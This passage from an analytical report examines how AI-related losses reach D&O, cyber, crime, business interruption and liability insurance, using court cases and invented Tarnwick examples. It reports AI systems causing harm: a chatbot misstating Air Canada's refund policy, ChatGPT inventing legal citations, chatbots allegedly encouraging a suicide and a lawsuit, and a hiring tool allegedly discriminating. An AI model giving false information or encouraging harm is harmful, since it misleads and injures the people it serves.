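CRA found slightly fewer suits in 2025 than in 2024. It counted 14 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, and its lowest full year was 2023. Its count more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 but rose by only half from 2021 to 2025, so starting in 2023, as Allianz does, makes the growth look steeper.

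Cornerstone's remark that 2026 is on pace to nearly double the 2025 total is also an uncertain guide to the full year. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* shows that 12 of that year's 16 suits came in the first half. Doubling the half-year figure in July 2025 would have given a forecast of 24, 50% more than the actual total. First-half suits rose 25%, from 12 in 2025 to 15 in 2026.

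This time, though, investors kept filing suits. The D&O Diary, a blog, counted the year's twentieth AI-related suit on 17 August and later counted one against Endava, a technology consultancy, as the twenty-eighth. Kirby McInerney's *Securities Class Action Filed Against Endava plc* (2026), a law firm's notice to investors, shows that a suit was on file by 1 October. If that is the suit the blog counted, investors filed eight in about six weeks. The increase in 2026 looks real, though its size varies by source.

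Insurers pay far less than the sums reported for these suits. AI-related suits made up 13% of Cornerstone's main category of filings in the first half of 2026 but 73% of its "disclosure dollar loss", or $385 billion out of $529 billion. That loss is the fall in companies' market value at the end of the period the suits cover, like the $400 million at Tarnwick. Allianz put the average US securities settlement at $56 million in the first half of 2025, according to Ayers (2025), in *D&O claims surging to pre-pandemic levels*. If all 15 AI-related suits settled for that amount, the total would be $840 million, about 0.2% of the $385 billion. Suits against the largest companies could cost much more than the average, and others will cost only the lawyers' fees.

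Allianz's own estimate is closer to what insurers might pay. In its press release, Allianz mentions vehicle accidents and shareholder suits, and says "these cases" could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Hinton takes this to mean $100 million each, though it could also mean the total. For a single shareholder suit, $100 million would be well above the average settlement but plausible for a large company, which often buys its D&O cover in layers from several insurers.

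### What the industry expects

Allianz and The D&O Diary also surveyed 250 industry professionals in 25 countries. Hinton reports that 86% expect AI-related claims to have a major impact on D&O insurance, and 92% believe poor AI governance makes D&O claims more likely. Twenty-eight percent named AI washing as the top risk, another 28% named data privacy, and 20% named intellectual property disputes.

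About 215 people in the survey expect a major impact, but their answers don't measure how many claims insurers have received or what those claims will cost. The 92% figure is even weaker evidence, because few people in the business would deny that poor governance of anything makes claims more likely. The results are more useful as a guide to how insurers may behave, since underwriters who expect AI claims will probably ask more questions about AI before they sell a policy.

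### AI losses, or ordinary disclosure suits?

Investors have long sued companies for exaggerating their prospects when the share price fell. DLA Piper's lawyers say the AI suits largely follow "familiar plaintiff-side playbooks", and that some look like attacks on business strategy presented as securities claims. Alexander Aganin, who co-wrote Cornerstone's half-year report, told CFO Dive (2026) that the trend could continue if the shares of AI companies stay volatile. On that account, the number of suits depends at least partly on the stock market, whether or not any AI system fails.

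Of the 15 suits Cornerstone counted in early 2026, five concerned data centres, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends*. A company can mislead investors about a late or half-empty data centre without any AI making a mistake. Investors suing Commvault, a data protection company, complained about its revenue forecasts. Their case doesn't depend on whether the company described its AI falsely, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Adjacent Securities Litigation* (2026).

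Endava is the clearest example. It promoted itself as an "AI-native" business, and The D&O Diary counted the suit against it as AI-related while asking what that label should mean. But *Endava Securities Class Action (DAVA)* (Levine, 2026) explains that the investors allege Endava hid problems with its accounting for customer and supplier agreements and with its internal controls. They could have brought much the same case against a company that had nothing to do with AI.

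Lawyers have also moved from one subject to another before. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) compares the growth of AI suits with earlier waves over cryptocurrency and over shell companies that take other firms public. Cornerstone found only three cryptocurrency suits in the first half of 2026 and none about COVID-19. If AI suits replace suits on older subjects, a D&O insurer can have many more AI claims without more claims overall. That may have happened in 2025, when AI suits reached a record number, according to Secretariat, while total securities suits fell slightly. In the first half of 2026, however, total filings rose by 30%, partly because of AI suits.

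AI sometimes causes the loss fairly directly. Upstart's investors sued it again in April 2026, after Model 22, a version of its lending model, underperformed and the shares plunged. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) reports that the investors allege managers knew the model was badly calibrated. Although the investors are suing over what Upstart told them, as Section 10(b) requires, managers would have had much less to hide if the model had been better, assuming the allegation is right.

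The "but for" test, which involves removing AI from the complaint and seeing what remains, is useful here too. In Endava's case, the accounting allegations remain, so an insurer learns little by calling it an AI loss. Almost nothing remains of the GitLab suit, so it fits Allianz's AI-related category. Upstart's suit most deserves to be called an AI loss because the AI itself performed badly. Such cases are a minority. Of CRA's 87 suits, 25 included allegations that the company had concealed its AI's limitations or failures, 37 included allegations of AI washing, and 67 concerned demand for AI products or the money they would make. Many suits contained more than one kind of allegation.

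I think an insurer should therefore record both answers. The ordinary features of a disclosure suit, such as the fall in market value and the evidence of intent, probably predict the cost of a claim better than the suit's connection with AI does. That connection is still useful for deciding which companies to insure and at what price, because an insurer whose customers all depend on enthusiasm for AI could face many suits when that enthusiasm fades.

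A copyright lawsuit over AI can also lead to a claim on a D&O policy. The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026) describes suits involving Adobe, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, each of which had first faced claims from copyright holders over the material used to develop its AI. Shareholders then brought derivative suits, in which they sue executives on the company's behalf, alleging that management knowingly allowed the copying. D&O policies typically cover claims that directors failed in their duties, but not copyright liability. A D&O insurer can therefore have to pay for a dispute over training data even when its policy excludes the original copyright claim, which is one reason some insurers have considered adding AI exclusions.

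## How do attacks, fraud and outages involving AI reach cyber and crime policies?

A shareholder's complaint usually mentions AI, but a claim on a cyber or crime policy often doesn't, because the policyholder can be paid without mentioning it. Suppose a gang uses a deceptive email to steal the password of a purchasing manager at Tarnwick Lifts, copies the customer database, locks the factory's computers and demands a ransom, which Tarnwick refuses to pay. Tarnwick spends €400,000 on investigators and lawyers, €700,000 on rebuilding its systems and €200,000 on informing customers, and loses €2.5 million of profit while production is stopped. Its cyber insurer pays €3.55 million after the €250,000 deductible.

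To get that money, Tarnwick has to show that somebody entered its systems without permission and prove what the attack cost. The insurer owes €3.55 million whether or not the gang used a language model to write the email or the malware, so nobody has to establish whether it did.

AI can cost insurers money by making attacks more frequent or more successful. The effect would appear in the total number and size of claims, even if no claim file mentioned AI.

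### Are there more attacks?

As evidence that criminals are using AI, Allianz cites an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. The figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The headline of CrowdStrike's announcement refers to a surge in "AI-enabled attacks", but the text says that AI-enabled adversaries increased their operations by 89%. That figure can include attacks made without AI, because a gang that uses AI to write emails for one attack may break in the next time with a password it bought.

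On that wording, an attack is counted according to whether the attacker is judged to use AI, not whether AI was found in that particular attack. The count could therefore rise because more gangs adopt AI, even if they attack no more often than before. If ten gangs each carried out 100 attacks a year, and one of them used AI in 2024 and two did in 2025, attacks by AI-enabled gangs would double from 100 to 200 while the total stayed at 1,000. Following the same gangs in both years would avoid this problem, but an insurer would still need to know how many of the extra attacks succeeded and what they cost.

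CrowdStrike also found that attackers mostly use AI to improve their existing methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. The resulting insurance claims therefore look much like older ones.

Although attackers were more active, Allianz received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025). The severity of claims fell by more than 50%, and large claims (above €1 million) became about 30% less frequent. Allianz attributes these declines to large companies' spending on detection and response.

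These figures cover six months at one insurer, so losses could still rise later. But the figures show that AI-enabled gangs can become much more active without an insurer's losses rising in proportion. Some of the damage may also have moved to companies that Allianz doesn't insure. Allianz Commercial reports that attackers are turning to smaller firms, and that in Germany the losses of companies with cyber insurance rose by around 70% over four years while the economic damage from cyber crime rose by 250%.

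### What is early detection worth?

Businesses also use AI for cyber security, and more than two-thirds already did so by early 2025, according to Allianz Commercial's *Generative AI and evolving threats* (2025). AI can help them spot and stop attacks faster, which fits Allianz's finding that organisations with such tools have lower costs from breaches and interrupted business.

The tools probably explain some of that difference, because speed matters so much. CrowdStrike reports that criminal gangs in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others on the network, an interval it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late in either case. But the companies that buy AI detection tools probably also have larger security teams and better backups, so a simple comparison of users with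 non-users would overstate the software's effect. Comparing the same companies before and after they installed the tools would be more convincing, particularly if Allianz also published the size of the saving.

According to the November press release, as reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, an "AI-enhanced ransomware attack" that progresses to data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as an incident detected and contained early. Allianz's Michael Daum had made the same comparison in almost the same words in September 2025, but about ransomware attacks in general. The multiple stayed at 1,000 when Allianz added "AI-enhanced", so it can't measure how much AI adds to the cost of an attack.

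It compares two outcomes. In one, the security team finds an intruder on a single computer, resets some passwords and goes back to work. In the other, the company loses its data, its computers and several weeks of production. An invented example shows how little the ratio reveals about AI on either side. Suppose a contained attack costs €10,000 and a completed one costs €10 million, and a group of companies faces 100 attacks:

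| Situation | Contained early | Completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side uses AI | 80 | 20 | €200.8 million |
| AI helps the defenders | 90 | 10 | €100.9 million |
| AI helps the attackers | 70 | 30 | €300.7 million |

A completed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a contained one in every row, but AI halves the total cost in the second row and raises it by half in the third. To measure AI's effect, Allianz would have to report how often companies contain attacks with and without AI. The 1,000-times figure is a good reason to catch intruders quickly, as Daum argued in 2025.

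A completed attack is also expensive for reasons that have little to do with how it began. Business interruption makes up more than half the value of Allianz Commercial's cyber claims, and in the first half of 2025, large losses that included data theft cost more than twice as much as those that didn't. Attackers can interrupt a business or steal its data without using AI, for example by logging in with a stolen password.

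### When an employee makes the payment

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the firm's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to take part. Their faces and voices were deepfakes, generated by AI. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million, the figure that Hinton gives, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

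Arup also said that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems. This matters because cyber policies mainly cover the results of a break-in or a system failure, whereas the Arup employee had authority to use the bank accounts and chose to send the money. A crime policy is a more natural fit for theft, but older crime wordings often cover "computer fraud", in which a criminal uses a computer to take the victim's money. An insurer can argue that the clause doesn't cover a payment an employee makes willingly, even if deceived.

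American courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud clauses cover such payments, in cases that involved no AI. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against Apache, an oil company whose staff had changed a supplier's bank details after a fraudulent phone call and email. The court thought the email was incidental to the payment. Two years later, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Medidata, a software company that had lost about $4.8 million after receiving emails faked to look as if they came from its president. The court held that the clause applied because the criminals had manipulated Medidata's email system. A deepfake video call could resemble either case, depending on how the criminals set it up and what the policy says.

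Many insurers now offer separate cover for employees who are deceived into paying, under a name such as "social engineering fraud". It may be part of a crime policy or a cyber policy, and it often has a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. It may also require the employee to confirm any unusual request by calling a known phone number. Suppose a Tarnwick clerk sends €2 million abroad after a deepfake call. The result depends on which cover Tarnwick bought:

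| Cover | The deciding question | What the insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Crime policy that covers deceived employees, with a €5 million limit and a €100,000 deductible | Did a criminal deceive the clerk? | €1.9 million |
| The same policy, but covering computer fraud only | Did the criminal use a computer to take the money, or did the clerk send it? | €1.9 million or nothing |
| Tarnwick's cyber policy, with a €500,000 sub-limit for deceived employees | Did a criminal deceive the clerk? | €500,000 |
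| Either policy, with a condition that the clerk call a known number first | Did the clerk make the call? | Nothing, if the clerk didn't |

A criminal who imitated the finance director's voice without any software could produce the same four results, so the deepfake doesn't decide the outcome in any of these rows. AI matters because it makes the deception more convincing and weakens a check that used to work. For years, an employee who doubted an email could ask for a video call, but the call that Arup's employee got made the fraud succeed.

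If Tarnwick has both policies, the insurers may also disagree about which should pay first. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns brokers that one AI-related event can trigger several policies and lead to disputes over which one covers the loss, and that claims can depend on definitions, such as whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction". In February 2025, Allianz Commercial suggested that cyber insurance might expand to cover deepfake attacks explicitly. That would settle some of these disputes, but Tarnwick would still have to pay €1.5 million itself unless the policy also raised the €500,000 sub-limit.

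An AI loss can also be hidden because part of it is uninsured. Tarnwick's cyber insurer would record a €500,000 claim for social engineering. Even if it later labelled the claim as AI-related, its payments would not include the other three-quarters of the stolen money.

### The FBI's $893 million

Coalition, a cyber insurer, warns that AI could raise claims and premiums as financial fraud and business email compromise become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*). In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier, or takes over their account, to redirect a payment.

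To show the size of the problem, Allianz cites an FBI figure of $893 million in AI-related cybercrime losses in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) bases this figure on 22,364 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the centre that year and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average AI-related complaint involved roughly $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

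The FBI uses "AI Related" as a descriptor, an extra label on complaints that it also counts under a crime type such as investment fraud or extortion. The $893 million under that label is therefore already part of the crime-type totals, and adding it to them would count the same money twice. Insurers' claims systems mostly lack a separate field like this.

The label covers complaints that "referenced AI", according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the count depends heavily on what victims noticed and reported. A person who didn't realise a voice was cloned would have no reason to mention AI. For that reason, the FBI has said the true number may be higher, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total "a floor".

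That is probably right about the missing complaints, but too confident about the ones the FBI counted. The FBI's total is best understood as losses in which somebody mentioned AI. Somebody who loses $50,000 to a fake investment scheme that promised an "AI trading robot" will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals used none. And when criminals did use AI, the total includes the full loss, even money they would have stolen with an ordinary email.

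Most of the $893 million would not reach a company's insurer. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, according to iTnews, and people typically lose their own savings in them. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, though that figure overlaps with the investment scams. All other AI-related crime, including romance fraud and fake calls from relatives in distress, accounts for about $261 million. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise, the category closest to the payments that crime insurance covers. Even if all of the $261 million were business email compromise, it would make up less than 9% of those losses.

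The FBI's data is even less useful for ransomware. Victims reported only $32.3 million of ransomware losses in 2025 across 3,611 complaints, an average of about $9,000. The FBI says these losses don't normally include lost business, staff time, equipment or the cost of outside specialists, and that some victims report no amount at all. These exclusions would leave out nearly all of the €3.8 million at Tarnwick. A large AI-assisted ransomware attack could add little or nothing to the $893 million and still cost an insurer several million.

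It is also too early to identify a trend. PPC Land reports that the FBI first counted AI losses separately in its 2025 report, so it has no comparable figure for 2024. The next annual report will allow a comparison, though an increase could partly reflect victims becoming more likely to suspect AI.

### Back to pen and paper

Allianz describes two examples of AI-dependency losses, in which AI doesn't start the trouble but reliance on it makes things worse.

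One example concerns a large retailer that used AI to forecast demand, manage stock and run its warehouses. According to Netzwoche, an outage at an IT service provider cut the retailer off from its AI-based control of warehouses and deliveries. Hinton describes the outage as "cyber-related" and says distribution centres had to switch to paper. Staff picked the wrong products, stock records became unreliable and deliveries ran late.

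In the other case, a cyber attack forced staff at a large company to process millions of dollars of transactions with pen and paper. That figure is the value of the transactions, not the loss, which would consist of overtime, mistakes and any business the company had to turn away. Daum believes dependency on AI contributed more to both losses than the original outage or attack did.

Both losses can reach a cyber policy through its business interruption cover, which pays for lost profit and extra costs while systems are down. If criminals attack the company's own computers, the ordinary cover applies. If the failure is at a supplier, the company needs an extension, usually called dependent or contingent business interruption. This extension often has a sub-limit, partly because one supplier's outage can affect many of an insurer's customers. Both kinds of cover usually start only after a waiting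 period of several hours, so insurers don't pay for every brief interruption.

Neither kind of cover requires anyone to separate AI's part from the rest. To test Daum's judgement, though, somebody has to estimate how the same outage would have gone under different conditions. Consider an invented retailer that normally earns €1 million of gross profit a day. Its warehouse platform fails for six days, and afterwards the retailer needs time to correct its stock records and clear the backlog. The first column of figures below is what happened, and the other two are estimates:

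| | AI platform, no practised fallback | Ordinary software, no practised fallback | AI platform, practised fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the outage | 70% for 6 days: €4.2 million | 65% for 6 days: €3.9 million | 40% for 6 days: €2.4 million |
| Profit lost during recovery | 20% for 8 days: €1.6 million | 15% for 8 days: €1.2 million | 10% for 3 days: €0.3 million |
| Extra staff | €0.7 million | €0.7 million | €0.3 million |
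| Total | €6.5 million | €5.8 million | €3.0 million |

With a practised fallback, the retailer would have lost only the €3 million caused by the outage itself. The other €3.5 million comes from depending on a system without being ready to lose it. On these figures Daum would be right, because the dependency cost more than the outage.

However, a retailer with ordinary warehouse software would have lost €5.8 million, because its staff would have been just as unprepared. Only €700,000 of the loss is specific to AI, perhaps because staff no longer knew how to forecast demand without it. Any company that relied on computers and never rehearsed for their failure could have suffered the other €2.8 million of the dependency loss. Allianz's definition combines reliance on AI with "insufficient fallback capabilities", so its AI-dependency category could include the whole €3.5 million.

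Companies lacked a fallback before they used AI in their warehouses. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber Security Resilience 2025* (2025) includes a chapter on how ransomware attacks show the need for workarounds when business stops. The two cases are good evidence that companies lack a fallback but weaker evidence that AI made things worse, because Allianz's disclosures don't show how a similar company without AI would have coped.

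AI could well make the problem worse over time. A warehouse that replaced paper with a simple database may still employ people who know where everything is. But if AI chooses the storage locations for a few years, perhaps changing them every night, the warehouse may have no layout that a person could memorise. The gap between the first two columns would then grow, and more of the loss would properly count as an AI loss.

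The insurer's payment doesn't rise as fast as the loss. Suppose the retailer's policy has a 12-hour waiting period and a €5 million sub-limit for failures at suppliers. The waiting period removes €350,000 from the €6.5 million loss, and the insurer pays €5 million of the remaining €6.15 million. With a practised fallback, the waiting period would remove €200,000 and the insurer would pay €2.8 million. The missing fallback therefore costs the insurer €2.2 million and the retailer €1.3 million. The insurer has good reason to ask about paper procedures before it sells the policy, whether or not AI runs the warehouse.

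Allianz may already have the records to study this properly. Allianz Commercial's *News and insights* lists an October 2026 analysis of almost 8,000 business interruption claims from the past five years, worth almost €7 billion in total, or a little under €900,000 each on average. To settle such a claim, an adjuster has to work out how long the disruption lasted and how much profit the company lost, so an analyst could compare how quickly similar companies recovered from similar outages with and without AI. It would be hard to find out which companies used AI and what fallback they had, because nobody needed that information to pay the claims.

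## How does harm done by AI systems reach liability policies?

Attacks and outages mostly hurt the company that bought the policy, whereas liability insurance covers harm to other people. Allianz's main example is a truck crash in which, according to Hinton, a victim claimed that the truck's driver-assist system had failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. Allianz uses the case to illustrate a direct AI loss. Calling it that assumes the victim's claim is true.

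### One crash, several policies

The victim can sue anybody whose carelessness or product may have contributed to the crash, and each defendant will turn to a different insurer:

| Possible defendant | What the victim might allege | Policy that would normally pay |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Changed lanes without checking the mirrors | The haulage company's motor policy |
| Haulage company | Is responsible for its driver's mistake, or trained the driver badly | The same motor policy, then any excess policy above it |
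| Truck maker | Sold a truck with a defective safety system | The maker's product liability policy |
| Software supplier | Wrote detection software that missed the vehicle | The supplier's product liability or professional liability policy |

The software supplier's position is the least certain. Deloitte suggested that product liability insurance, or even professional liability insurance for the people whose code malfunctioned, might cover such accidents. But professional policies for technology companies often exclude bodily injury, and some general liability policies exclude professional services. A supplier with both types of policy could therefore have its claim rejected by both insurers.

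Someone also has to work out why the truck hit the other vehicle. Deloitte lists software errors, manufacturing defects, failing sensors, network outages and cyber attacks as possible causes, even when a person is at the wheel. The driver may also have turned the system off. If it was on, the truck maker will probably argue that the driver still had to watch the road.

In August 2025, a Florida jury had to divide the blame in this way in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had gone through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Some US states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a maker facing a similar verdict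 there might have to pay most of what it owed itself.

An insurer's payment can also depend on how much cover the other defendants have. US federal rules require most interstate hauliers of ordinary freight to carry only $750,000 of liability cover. Suppose a jury awards a crash victim $30 million, and the haulage company has $5 million of insurance and no other money. In some US states each defendant owes only its own share. In others the victim can collect the shortfall from any defendant who can pay, here the truck maker:

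| Defendant | Share of blame | Share of the award | Paid if each owes only its share | Paid if the maker covers the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | 60% | $18 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Truck maker | 25% | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Software supplier | 15% | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Total | 100% | $30 million | $17 million | $30 million |

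In the last column, the truck maker's insurer pays more than two-thirds of the award, although the truck maker is only a quarter to blame. Victims therefore have a strong reason to look for a defect in the safety system when the haulage company has little insurance. This could make product liability claims over AI more frequent and more expensive than AI's part in the accidents would suggest.

German victims have less need to look for a defect. Allianz's *Get ready for driverless driving* explains that the vehicle owner's insurance in Germany covers anybody the vehicle injures, even if the driver made no mistake. The motor insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the truck maker. If it doesn't think recovery is worth the expense, it will record the crash as an ordinary road accident, and nobody will examine the software. A crash that could be a well-documented AI claim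 in Florida could therefore go unrecognized as one in Bavaria.

Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* argues that liability should stay with the vehicle owner, which would keep the victim's claim with the owner's insurer. It also argues that insurers need unrestricted access to the vehicle's safety data to investigate the cause. Wyard (2026) of Allianz UK, in *Allianz’s Wyard on motor insurance shifting from drivers to tech risk*, expects autonomous vehicles to reshape liability. These views are compatible because the motor insurer could keep paying victims while recovering more of the money from technology companies, provided it can get the data.

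Driver-assist systems can make roads safer and still expose their makers to new liability claims. Allianz UK described a study of 700 accidents, which estimated that the driver could have avoided a third of them with a direct view of the other road users or an active blind-spot assistant. Suppose a fleet has 300 blind-spot crashes a year, and a new system prevents 200 of them. Motor insurers receive 200 fewer claims, but the system's maker could now face suits over the 100 crashes the system failed to prevent.

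### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue software companies. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

Both directives impose strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

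Other changes affect AI more than ordinary machinery. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after sale. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply a security update. The claimant can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

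Suppose a Tarnwick forklift with an AI braking system, sold in January 2027, fails to stop and hits a warehouse worker and a rack of furniture. The worker can use the directive to sue Tarnwick, the supplier of the braking software, or both, and can recover the full amount from either. The warehouse company can't use it to claim for the rack, because the directive protects only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for work. The worker generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, its cause and who is responsible. The right to sue ends ten years after the forklift reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Tarnwick's product liability insurers could therefore receive claims over this forklift until 2037, and in rare cases into the 2050s.

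The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It doesn't treat information as a product, so whether it covers a chatbot whose only defect is what it wrote is open to dispute. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law will therefore still decide most disputes over bad advice and biased decisions.

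### Who pays, the developer or the business that uses the model?

Many businesses use AI models that another company developed. Lawyers call these businesses deployers. Customers usually deal only with the deployer and tend to sue it first.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, is the best-known example. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded the passenger about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum would fall below almost any company's deductible, but the reasoning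 would be much the same if a business customer lost millions.

The deployer can then try to recover its payment from the developer, but their contract may allow it to recover little. Developers' terms commonly disclaim responsibility for wrong answers and cap any liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose Tarnwick pays €20,000 a year for a model that gives it the wrong aisle widths, and its professional liability insurer pays €500,000 to the importer. The insurer has only the rights Tarnwick had against the developer, so under such a cap it could recover €20,000 at most.

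Several large developers, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, promise in their contracts to protect business customers from copyright suits over a model's output, under certain conditions. Much of the copyright risk therefore goes back to the developer and any insurance it has, while the risk of bad advice tends to stay with the deployer's insurer.

A person who never signed the developer's terms can try to sue the developer directly. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to reopen a disability case that she and Nippon had settled. According to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026), Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI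 Foundation et al* (2026) records OpenAI's answer that any complaint about misuse should be directed at the user. The two sides were still arguing in July 2026, according to Mealey's.

If Nippon wins, professional liability insurers could face claims from people who were never their policyholders' clients. If OpenAI wins, the woman probably couldn't pay Nippon's legal costs and would have no professional liability policy to cover them, so Nippon would bear them itself.

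### Invented citations and biased hiring

The Lloyd's Market Association analysed four scenarios in its survey, including one in which AI gives clients wrong advice. Lawyers have already provided many public examples. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Professional liability policies usually exclude such fines, although some pay for a lawyer's defence against them.

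The policy would mainly apply if the client sued the lawyers for negligence, which can be hard to prove. The client generally has to show that the case would have succeeded with a competent lawyer. In *Mata*, the judge dismissed the client's injury claim the same day he sanctioned the lawyers, because it was filed too late, and real citations might not have saved it. A court can therefore punish lawyers for an obvious AI error that costs the client nothing, and their insurer might pay little or nothing.

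A job applicant who suspects a biased screening tool would normally sue the employer, whose employment practices liability policy covers discrimination claims. Derek Mobley instead sued Workday, whose software many employers use to sort applications, alleging that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

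This theory could leave a software company with the wrong insurance. An employment practices policy is designed for a company's treatment of its own staff and applicants, but Mobley applied to Workday's customers. Workday's professional liability policy would be a more natural fit, but some professional policies exclude discrimination. An underwriter would also have to consider that one vendor's tool can affect people applying to thousands of companies, while a biased manager affects applicants to only one.

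### Harmful chatbot output, and what counts as an accident

*How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, by Ryan, Vance and Boley, discusses how commercial general liability (CGL) policies may apply to suits that blame chatbots for mental and physical injuries. The most prominent suit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including those over the app's design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on either argument.

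SDV's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* discusses a similar suit over Google's Gemini and lists model developers, platforms, deployers and users among the possible defendants. Any of them may claim on a general liability policy. These policies cover bodily injury from an "occurrence", which the standard wording defines as an accident. An insurer can argue that the consequences of deliberately designing a chatbot to be engaging are not an accident.

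A court accepted that argument in February 2026, in a case about social media. Many families, school districts and states had sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young users. Meta asked its general liability insurers to pay for its defence. According to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits*, most refused, and several asked a Delaware court to confirm that they owed nothing.

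A US general liability insurer normally has to defend a whole suit if any of its allegations might fall within the policy, even if the policyholder would probably win. The suits against Meta alleged negligence, which usually suggests an accident, but the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, looked at the conduct they described. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* explains that the court considered whether the suits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct and, if Meta's acts were deliberate, whether a separate, unforeseen event caused the harm. The court answered no to both, so the insurers owed Meta no defence.

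The ruling is expensive for Meta. A month later, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars in one of these cases (Salimbene and Fliegel, 2026, *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*), and Meta said it would appeal. The ruling also worries policyholders' lawyers, one of whom told Insurance Journal that Delaware courts were hollowing out the duty to defend, pointing to a 2022 decision that Chubb didn't have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against certain opioid suits. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* calls the Meta decision "an early skirmish" and notes that the Delaware Supreme Court may take a different view.

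The reasoning in the Meta ruling probably applies to some AI losses better than others. If parents allege that a company tuned a chatbot to keep teenagers talking, its insurer can rely on the ruling almost directly. If a chatbot gives somebody the wrong dose of a medicine, the company can argue that the error was an unforeseen event, because it launched the chatbot deliberately but didn't intend that answer. The truck crash is an even clearer case for coverage. Engineers deliberately choose every setting in a driver-assist system, but the system's failure to detect a vehicle is the sort of mishap people buy liability insurance for. Product liability insurance would cover almost nothing if deliberate design alone ruled out an accident.

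No court appears to have ruled on whether an ordinary liability policy covers harm from a generative model or an AI agent. An older case involved facial recognition. Wynndalco, an Illinois technology company, had helped supply the Chicago police with Clearview AI's software, which matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet. People in those photographs sued under the state's biometric privacy law. Wynndalco's insurer, Citizens, refused to defend it, citing an exclusion for breaches of laws on the handling of information. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the exclusion was ambiguous and that Citizens had to defend Wynndalco.

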